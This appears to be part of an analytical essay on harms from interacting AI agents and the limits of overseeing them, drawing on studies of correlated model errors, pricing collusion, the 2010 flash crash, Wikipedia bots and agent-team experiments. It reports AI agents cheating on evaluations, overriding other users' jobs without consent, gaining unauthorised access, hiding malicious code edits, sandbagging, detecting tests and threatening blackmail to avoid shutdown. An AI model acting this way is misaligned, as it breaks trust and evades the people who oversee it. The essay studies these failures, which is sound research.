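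Using different models helps less than one might expect. In the same study, answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The cause is uncertain, since either similar training text or questions with one especially tempting wrong answer could produce this pattern.

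Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Good judgment explains some of that gap, because firms that judge well will agree about who is unsuitable. But if the models all misjudge an applicant in the same way, the applicant cannot count on another firm to correct the mistake.

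Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

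Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to any of them.

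How much two models' errors overlap depends on the task and the versions compared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 other tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although eight other models averaged 0.90 among themselves. Buying from two companies may therefore bring substantial independence or almost none, so the buyer has to measure it on the intended task.

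Hossain and colleagues made a panel of judges more independent by mixing strong judges with weak ones. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.83. The mixed panel was not always more accurate. On the set of comparisons where the three strongest judges did best, their majority was right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel 91.5%. On a second set, about the safety of responses, the strong judges were individually right only about 71% of the time. There the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the strong judges' majority 68%.

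## Harmful collective outcomes that no participant intends

The third premise of the argument is that interaction among participants can produce bad collective outcomes that none of them intends. An outcome is unintended if nobody aimed at it, even if somebody could have foreseen it. The people it affects may disagree about whether it is bad, because they may judge it by different standards.

The simplest test of an outcome is whether some participants could have done better without anyone doing worse. In the shared-server experiment, two of the failed jobs could have run on the idle server without harming the others. Few cases are this clear. When a clinic moves a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient, it helps one person and makes another worse off, so anyone who judges the result has to weigh the two. Researchers usually do this by choosing a score, such as the total value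 of the work completed. Such a score can leave out people who had no say in the outcome.

### Price collusion

Pricing algorithms are a hard case because high prices benefit every firm that sets them and harm only the customers. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $20, and 100 customers a week will each pay up to $40. If both shops charge $40 and share the customers equally, each makes a weekly profit of 50 × $20 = $1,000. A shop that cuts its price to $38 gets all the customers and makes 100 × $18 = $1,800, but only until its rival responds. If the rival matches the cut, each makes $900, and further undercutting may leave both with almost no profit. A program that learns from these results may therefore keep charging $40.

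In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues drew wide attention to the possibility that pricing programs could learn to collude. They simulated programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and estimates the long-run reward from each. In their 2024 review of human-machine systems, Tsvetkova and colleagues report several simulations in which such programs learned to charge anti-competitive prices without communicating. In laboratory experiments with small markets, the algorithms often colluded more than people did, and people colluded more when they traded alongside algorithms.

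Observational studies of petrol stations and online shops point the same way but are harder to interpret. The review lists other ways algorithms can weaken competition. For example, better demand forecasts can help an existing cartel hold together, and prices can rise when some firms have better pricing technology than others. High prices after firms adopt algorithms therefore do not by themselves show that the algorithms learned to collude.

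It is also debatable whether this outcome is unintended. The firms want profits, but nobody has to tell the programs to collude, and there may be no agreement for an investigator to find. A firm that notices the high prices, understands the cause and keeps its program running comes closer to intending the result. Either way, asking the firms whether they are satisfied would not reveal the harm.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

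On 6 May 2010, prices in US financial markets collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. The official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, is a joint report by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate the US futures and securities markets. It places the start of the crash in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades only electronically. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length and adds an analysis of E-mini trades from that day and the three before it. Together they give the following sequence.

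1. At 2:32 p.m., with prices volatile and buyers growing scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought some of the first contracts. These firms normally resell soon afterwards and hold little. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days.
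3. Other traders bought the cheapening E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, to profit from the price gap. This passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.
4. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise.
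6. Many individual shares went on falling, partly because the drop had triggered customers' standing orders to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

The fund's program sold faster when trading volume rose, so its own sales could cause it to sell faster still. The rule makes sense if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when intermediaries rapidly sell the same contracts to one another, as they did that afternoon, and the program then sells faster even though no new buyer has arrived.

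The press widely named the investment firm Waddell & Reed as the seller. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the firm said that perhaps 250 other investors had been trading the E-mini that day and that it had not meant to disrupt the market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers before the large sale began.

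Later research disagrees about how much each party contributed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the previous three days, whereas slower intermediaries changed theirs. A review by Tsvetkova and colleagues concludes that fast algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse by amplifying volatility. If both findings are right, firms can contribute to a crash by trading as they normally do. However, the official account relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the agreement between their analysis and the official account is not independent confirmation.

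The seller's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program only placed orders that waited for buyers, and never orders that would trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite other researchers who found that half of its orders waited for buyers and half were market orders, which trade immediately. An early commentary, *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the regulators had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

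US authorities later prosecuted a trader for spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of letting them trade. If spoofing added to the pressure on prices, the crash would be a poorer example of harm without wrongdoing, because one participant was deliberately deceiving the others. It could still be an example of harm that nobody intended, since a spoofer wants prices to move a little and doesn't need a crash.

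### Bots reverting one another on Wikipedia

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often bots reverted, or undid, one another's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. But bots made far more edits than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts.

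Most of these reverts came from bots that maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. Their owners had no formal means of coordinating, and the language editions had slightly different naming rules. The study concluded that bots designed to help the encyclopedia could end up continually reverting each other. It also suggested that this conflict had probably ended, because Wikipedia moved the links to a central database in 2013.

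*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) re-examined such reverts and concluded that very few were conflicts. In one example, from February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then updated an old address so that it led to the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the address again. The edit history shows DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and only the human editors had disagreed.

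Counting reverts can be even more misleading. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in twenty days. It was deleting links that the new database had made redundant, and its operator had approval from the communities concerned.

Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the summaries that bots attach to their edits. On English Wikipedia, 94% of bot-bot reverts to articles involved updating links or redirects, and they identified only 1.39% as fights. They left 1.07% unclassified and accept that they may have missed some fights. The summaries can also be wrong, so they checked random samples of edits to reduce the risk of misclassifying reverts. In 2016, for example, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references while its summaries still described the edits as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage, and the two bots reverted each other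 396 times on 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer fixed the bug.

Another genuine fight, between Mathbot and FrescoBot, did not involve a bug. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form. FrescoBot shortened the links, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, although the two developers had no real disagreement about how links should look. Mathbot's developer changed the program after somebody raised the issue on a discussion page. The harm was small, but the case illustrates the premise better than the large revert counts do, because each bot did what its owner wanted and their combined edits were useless.

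### A team of agents builds a sepsis classifier

The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* worked for one principal and shared the same goals, unlike traders, who compete, and the Wikipedia bots, which had different owners. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the sepsis task described earlier, in which the safety target and the cost limit conflict, to single agents and to teams of a manager and eight coders. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested each finished program on 100 others, of which 28 were sepsis cases.

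Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. If the program treats n of the 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is

(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n.

To catch 95% of the sepsis cases, the program has to treat at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445. To stay within the $1,000 limit, it can treat no more than 14, so at least half of the sepsis cases go untreated. According to the task description, a missed case is fatal.

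On a second task, the agents wrote a program that recommends 50 news articles. It was supposed to attract many views while keeping misinformation to 5% of the list or less, but the most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation. The table shows how far teams fell short of a single agent on safety. Safety is the share of cases caught in the sepsis task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the news task.

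| Model | Sepsis gap (percentage points) | News gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

A developer who knew only one column could not have predicted the other. The gaps also depend on using safety as the standard. A program that treats fewer patients costs less, so an owner who cared only about the budget would have preferred the teams' work.

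Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and then tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some coders who saw the harm assigned it to someone else or argued that it needed no fixing, and others did not mention it.

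Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers compared runs with similar testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. This percentage is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because the researchers assigned work to teams or single agents at random but only observed which groups tested their programs. Groups that tested may have differed in other ways. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for just 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore explain the sepsis result but not how teams perform in general.

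Many plausible remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review one another's work, reviews that focused on safety, requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Appointing one coder as safety lead helped more, but the results varied between models. A safety specification written by the manager had a modest effect. The coders did not test the program more often, so the specification apparently worked by making them more cautious.

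The lead and the specification together brought sepsis teams to the level of single agents with every model. On the news task, they brought teams within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points behind. A similar arrangement worked on a third task, in which an independent ethics lead had authority over teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so the remedies may not work as well with other models.

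### Separate agents for separate users

Agents that act for different people have more reason to interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings, in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging software changes. The table gives results for three settings in which the agents could message one another. The budget and merge-queue scores are percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic scores are percentages of urgent cases handled successfully.

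| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent to run their jobs overnight, and together they wanted more computing than their shared budget allowed. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), but the budget was 100 million. Teams that could not send messages reached only 7% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

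Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Interference that the affected users would resent can therefore raise the group's score, and an agent that respects others' work may lower it.

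Teams of every size scored higher when they were given an additional agent to lead them that had no jobs of its own. When this lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

**The merge queue.** Four users each wanted a software fix merged before a deadline, but there was not enough time to test all four. Coordinators nearly always merged the more valuable fixes first, whereas teams put only 19% to 49% of pairs in order of value. Teams of both models reached 97% of the best achievable value when they knew the release manager's priorities and had a lead that began by dropping the last fix, though this figure comes from only five runs per scenario. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well once they knew the priorities, and Sonnet 5 agents did too if they were also told to drop the last fix.

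Urgent patients contacted a clinic that had no free appointments, so fitting one in meant moving a routine patient. A case counted as a success if the urgent patient had an appointment before the deadline and the routine patient had a new one. Separate agents did worst relative to the coordinator when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the separate agents succeeded in 57% of these cases and the coordinator in 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the success rates were 93% for the separate agents and 97% for the coordinator.

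In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information does not explain all the failures. Opus 5 agents tended to book the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Opus 5 teams did better without messages, succeeding in 81% of cases compared with 69.5% in matching runs with messages, perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

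Giving every agent plain instructions closed the gap. The most effective instructions were to give urgent patients a same-day visit rather than an alternative, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' results. The coordinators did not receive these instructions, so the comparison does not show that separate agents are better than a coordinator with equally good instructions.

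**The group order.** Groups ordered food or booked restaurants and trips, and one user made a particular request, such as to have only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message was in its working context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the other cases, the agent placed the order before the message reached it.

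Letting only one agent check out made no difference, but blocking checkout until that agent had read its messages worked better. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with this block and 45.5% of the time without any change. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

### Is it enough to align each agent?

Alignment is not enough if an aligned agent only has to serve its principal faithfully. A program that keeps prices high serves its owner well, and Mathbot and FrescoBot both did what their owners wanted. Making such agents more loyal would not help the people they harm.

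A more demanding definition of alignment would require each agent to care about everyone its actions affect. The sepsis teams partly test this, because Anthropic trains its models to behave ethically as well as to follow instructions, and the same model usually did better alone. A defender of individual alignment can reply that these agents were not aligned well enough, since a conscientious coder who saw the program discharging sepsis patients would have intervened. But developers also have good reason to train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work whenever it disagrees can also do harm. Whether an agent should intervene depends on who else is responsible, and in these experiments the agents needed assigned roles to settle that.

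The clinic case supports the defender more, because the remedy consisted entirely of instructions to individual agents and nobody was in charge of the team. But well-meaning agents would still have needed those instructions, because an agent that refuses to move a stranger's appointment may be acting considerately. The clinic has to decide that urgent patients come first, and every agent has to know this. In the group order, some agents lacked a message they needed, and a more considerate agent would have failed in the same way unless it had also learned to check its messages before paying.

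These studies do not establish how common such failures are. The users in both were simulated, so no real person had anything at stake, and the researchers designed the tasks so that goals or requests would conflict. Agents that share a calendar with plenty of free appointments might cause no trouble. People also leave problems to one another and place orders before everyone has replied. Neither study included teams of people, so the results do not show that replacing people with agents makes groups perform worse. Paliskara and colleagues propose training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, but they did not test this. If agents trained this way did well in unfamiliar settings, without a lead or local instructions, that would be the best evidence so far that individual alignment can be enough.

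## Why adaptive and unpredictable agents are harder to oversee

Participants are easier to watch and correct when their behaviour is familiar. Staff at a clinic that has used the same booking program for years know how it handles a duplicate request and how to undo the damage. If the program learns from each booking, or its vendor updates it every month, some of that knowledge goes out of date. The fourth premise of the argument for norms is that such adaptation makes bad collective outcomes harder to foresee and correct.

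### Sources of unpredictability

Agents can also be unpredictable without adapting. A booking agent might surprise the clinic for any of these reasons:

- **Chance.** Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the agent may answer identical requests differently. The clinic cannot predict a single answer but can estimate how often each one occurs.
- **Complexity.** Even when every participant follows known rules, there may be no way to find out the result except by running the system. Attendance in Arthur's El Farol simulation was of this kind.
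- **Hidden internals.** The agent's behaviour may depend on something that the clinic cannot inspect, or that nobody can yet interpret.
- **Learning.** The agent may act differently from last month because of what has happened since.
- **Response to being watched.** The agent may behave in one way when it detects oversight and in another when it does not.

Longer observation helps when an agent's behaviour varies by chance, because it gives a better estimate of the odds. It helps less when the agent learns, since older records describe how the agent behaved before it changed. If the agent behaves well only when it detects an observer, more observation can make the clinic more confident without showing how the agent behaves unobserved.

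An agent can surprise its overseers even when it has not changed, because they cannot see its internals. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a video game called CoinRun. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, seeking the coin and running to the right had looked the same.

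### Predicting moves and predicting results

A club player cannot reliably predict a strong chess program's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the player can be very confident that the program will win, because everyone knows its goal, the rules stay fixed during the game, and both sides can see who has won.

Predictions of this sort are often enough for overseers. A clinic does not need to know the order in which an agent tries the free slots, as long as urgent patients get appointments. But an agent's skill helps predict results only if the agent has the right goal, and the CoinRun agents were skilful at reaching the wrong place. Skill is also a poor predictor when equally skilled agents compete. Nobody can be confident that a chess program will beat a copy of itself, and the nine agents in the shared-server experiment could not all get a place on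 the larger server.

An agent's individual moves matter when they can do harm, unlike a chess program's moves, which affect only the board. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find hidden strings of text. An observer could have predicted that the models would look for the strings, but not everything they would do to get them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), one task had no solution because AISI had set it up wrongly. A model attempting it kept trying, and set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

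### What clean tests can establish

Suppose a developer runs an agent 3,000 times in tests and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the probability of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of clean runs. The test result does not rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but to bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs. About 74% of the time, a test of only 3,000 runs would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

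The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble actual use, that the developer recognises every failure, and that the agent stays the same afterwards. Modest departures from these assumptions can matter a great deal:

- If the tests consisted of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario determines whether the agent fails, the developer has 30 pieces of evidence. The bound is then about 10% of scenarios.
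- If 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests left out, the agent could fail on all of them, which would be 10,000 failures in a million.
- If the developer notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

Once an agent adapts and its behaviour changes, the 3,000 clean runs no longer place any statistical limit on its failure rate, because that limit assumes the agent stays the same. The runs may still be informative if the change was small, but someone has to show that it was, and the old tests cannot do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes in its list of limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Agents that learn from every case they handle are also harder to test because they have no finished version.

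### When measures and rules change behaviour

Test results can also stop being informative because people start to rely on them. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

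For example, a clinic might judge its booking agents by the average time between a request and the appointment. An agent can improve this average by finding earlier appointments, or by failing to register requests from patients who are hard to place. If it learns from the average alone, it will tend to do whichever is easier. The average was a reasonable guide to patients' experience until the clinic rewarded agents for it.

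The AISI tests show how this can happen when agents are evaluated. The models' scores depended on finding the hidden strings, and all five sometimes broke the rules to try to find them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, although nobody prompted the models to cheat. These are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. Successful cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The more capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends substantially on how developers train a model. If so, developers may be able to reduce it.

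In 1976 another economist, Robert Lucas, made a related point about forecasting the effects of new rules. Economists were using past data to estimate how people responded to economic conditions, then predicting a new policy's effects from those estimates. But people's past responses depended partly on the policies in place at the time. A new policy gives people reason to behave differently, so the estimates may no longer hold.

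Suppose a clinic receives 200 requests a day, of which 20 are marked urgent. It reserves 20 same-day appointments and announces that urgent requests will get them. Booking agents learn that marking a request urgent brings an earlier appointment, and soon they mark 80 requests a day that way. The original figure was correct, and might have stayed correct if the clinic had not based a rule on it. This can happen without any agent lying, because urgency is a matter of degree and each agent considers only its own patient.

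People respond to measures and rules in the same ways, but software may respond faster, and copies of one model may all respond at once. Overseers can protect a measure by combining it with others, auditing cases at random, or keeping it secret, although secrecy prevents participants from deliberately complying with the standard. Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions instead of extrapolating from what they did before. This is harder with agents whose internals nobody can interpret, but a clinic could at least test a new rule on the agents it expects to deal with.

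### Agents that learn from one another

An agent that learns from other learning agents may be studying behaviour that is about to change. In the example of the two kettle shops, a pricing program may learn that undercutting its rival nearly doubles its profit. But if the rival has learned the same thing, both cut their prices and both earn less. The program's estimate was accurate for the rival's old behaviour. Q-learning, the method in Calvano's pricing simulations, is mathematically guaranteed to eventually find the best policy, but the guarantee assumes that the environment's rules do not change, and they do change when other agents are learning too.

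Online auctions are an example involving people. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that "sniping" programs, which bid at the last moment, work mainly against amateurs who raise their bids a little at a time. Some bidders instead place a high bid early, which discourages newcomers from entering. Sniping also drives away the people it exploits, because first-time bidders who lose to a sniper are less likely to return. Studies of actual auctions found that sniping gained buyers very little or nothing, but a trial against inexperienced bidders could have made it look much more effective.

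The number of possible combinations of agents makes a system hard for an overseer to test. If ten agents each have three possible versions, they can form 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different groups. Running each group 3,000 times would take about 177 million runs, and one new version of one agent would add thousands more groups. Testing the agents separately takes far less work but can miss what they do together. Pierucci and colleagues call it "agentic alignment drift" when agents that each pass such a test come to collude through repeated interaction. Their paper is theoretical, but it cites simulated markets in which language-model agents divided up products among themselves without being told to.

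Agents that learn from each other can settle into stable behavior, as when pricing programs reach high prices and stay there. Such prices are easy to predict but still bad for customers, and the overseer's difficulty lies in correcting them or proving that anyone did wrong.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Even an overseer who sees everything may have too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, made this precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety relates the number of different disturbances a system faces to the number of different responses available to its regulator.

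Suppose that 64 kinds of disturbance can affect a booking system and that its overseer has 8 possible responses. Ashby assumed that if two different disturbances meet with the same response, they lead to different outcomes. With 64 disturbances and only 8 responses, the overseer has to use at least one response for 8 or more disturbances, and these lead to 8 or more outcomes. However cleverly the overseer chooses,

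number of outcomes ≥ 64/8 = 8.

Keeping the system to a single outcome would require 64 responses. If adaptation doubles the kinds of disturbance from 64 to 128, an overseer with 8 responses is left with at least 128/8 = 16 outcomes. The overseer would need 16 responses to have any chance of getting back to 8 outcomes.

These figures are the best an overseer can achieve under Ashby's assumption, and they require the overseer to recognise each kind of disturbance before responding. An overseer who cannot tell the disturbances apart has to respond to all of them in the same way, so all 64 outcomes remain possible.

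In practice, one response often corrects many faults. Cancelling a booking and making a new one may fix a duplicate, a wrong name or a double-booked room. Ashby's assumption then fails, and eight responses may be plenty. New behaviour makes oversight harder in this respect only if the existing responses do not correct it. Ashby's law also covers only the number of possible outcomes, not how bad they are. If eight outcomes remain, all of them could be tolerable, or one could be that a patient goes untreated.

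Switching an agent off is the broadest response, but it also stops the agent's useful work and may leave patients without appointments. Participants could instead correct one another. A hundred participants can notice and do more than a single overseer, which is one argument for governing through norms. Mutual correction works only if the corrections do not become new disturbances, as they did when Mathbot and FrescoBot kept undoing each other's edits.

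### How far tests and monitoring can be trusted

AISI published two assessments of oversight in 2026. The first, in May, drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, it found that existing methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on features that may not last, such as models that reason in readable text and have only a limited ability to game tests. The assessment identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track these features. The experts disagreed about how much this matters, including whether models will come to reason in a form that people cannot read, and whether watching for and blocking harmful actions would be enough if they did.

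AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. By December, AISI had results from testing new models before their release. In 96% of cases in one test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

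An agent that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but its suspicion could make a clean result much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests but suspects a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, only the other 120 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they put an upper bound of about 2.5% on its failure rate, instead of 0.1%.

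There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes did this, and thinks it may happen more often than researchers can detect. Models could also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test than they can, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities might not show that a model lacks them.

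Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI found that tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing unwanted goals, often relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In a widely reported experiment, models threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Most coverage did not stress that the researchers were trying to produce blackmail and had closed off the models' other options. The experiment showed that the models could blackmail someone, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

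METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

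This matters for adaptive agents because reassurance based on an agent's limited ability no longer holds once that ability grows. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Monitoring has also missed actual incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts involving internet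 access, and found the fourth incident, from January, only after coming across that set in August.

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that detection took at least several days in each of these and similar cases, and sometimes weeks or months. In one of AISI's own tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When someone pointed out the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Such edits make later investigation harder, and slow detection weakens any sanction that depends on it. Asking the model can't replace monitoring, because models in the cheating tests described their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time.

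All these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards included in its released versions. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how much overseers can miss than of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

### The case for adaptive agents

A predictable agent can still do harm. Anyone who had read the code of Mathbot and FrescoBot could have predicted their edits exactly, yet the two bots undid each other's work for two and a half years. A program able to learn that its changes kept disappearing might have stopped much sooner. The mutual fund's program in the 2010 crash also followed a fixed rule, and it kept selling as the price fell. Tsvetkova and colleagues also describe an experiment with bots trained on human behaviour that adapted more slowly than people. In a game that required players to form groups, people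 and bots playing together did worse than people playing only with people or bots playing only with bots.

Some unpredictability can be useful. In another experiment reviewed by Tsvetkova and colleagues, bots that sometimes acted at random helped groups of people coordinate faster when the bots had many connections in the network. The random moves helped the groups get out of arrangements where they were stuck, and this worked even when people knew they were dealing with bots.

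Adaptive agents may also handle cases that the norms' makers did not foresee. *Governance in Adaptive Normative Multiagent Systems for the Internet of Smart Things* (Viana, Caetano and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of three self-driving cars that reach an unmarked crossroads in Brazil at the same time. The pink car must give way to the yellow car on its right, and the yellow car must give way to the red car on its right. The red car has no car on its right, but it is turning left, so it must give way to the oncoming pink car. If all three obey the traffic code, none can move.

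Viana and colleagues propose a design in which agents can decide how to treat norms, but they did not report tests of it. The yellow car ignores the norms and goes first, and the other two let it pass. This ends the deadlock only because one car breaks the rules and the others don't. Two cars that both ignored the norms might collide. An agent that learned a further norm for this situation, such as letting the car on the main route go first, would be safer, as long as all the cars learned the same one.

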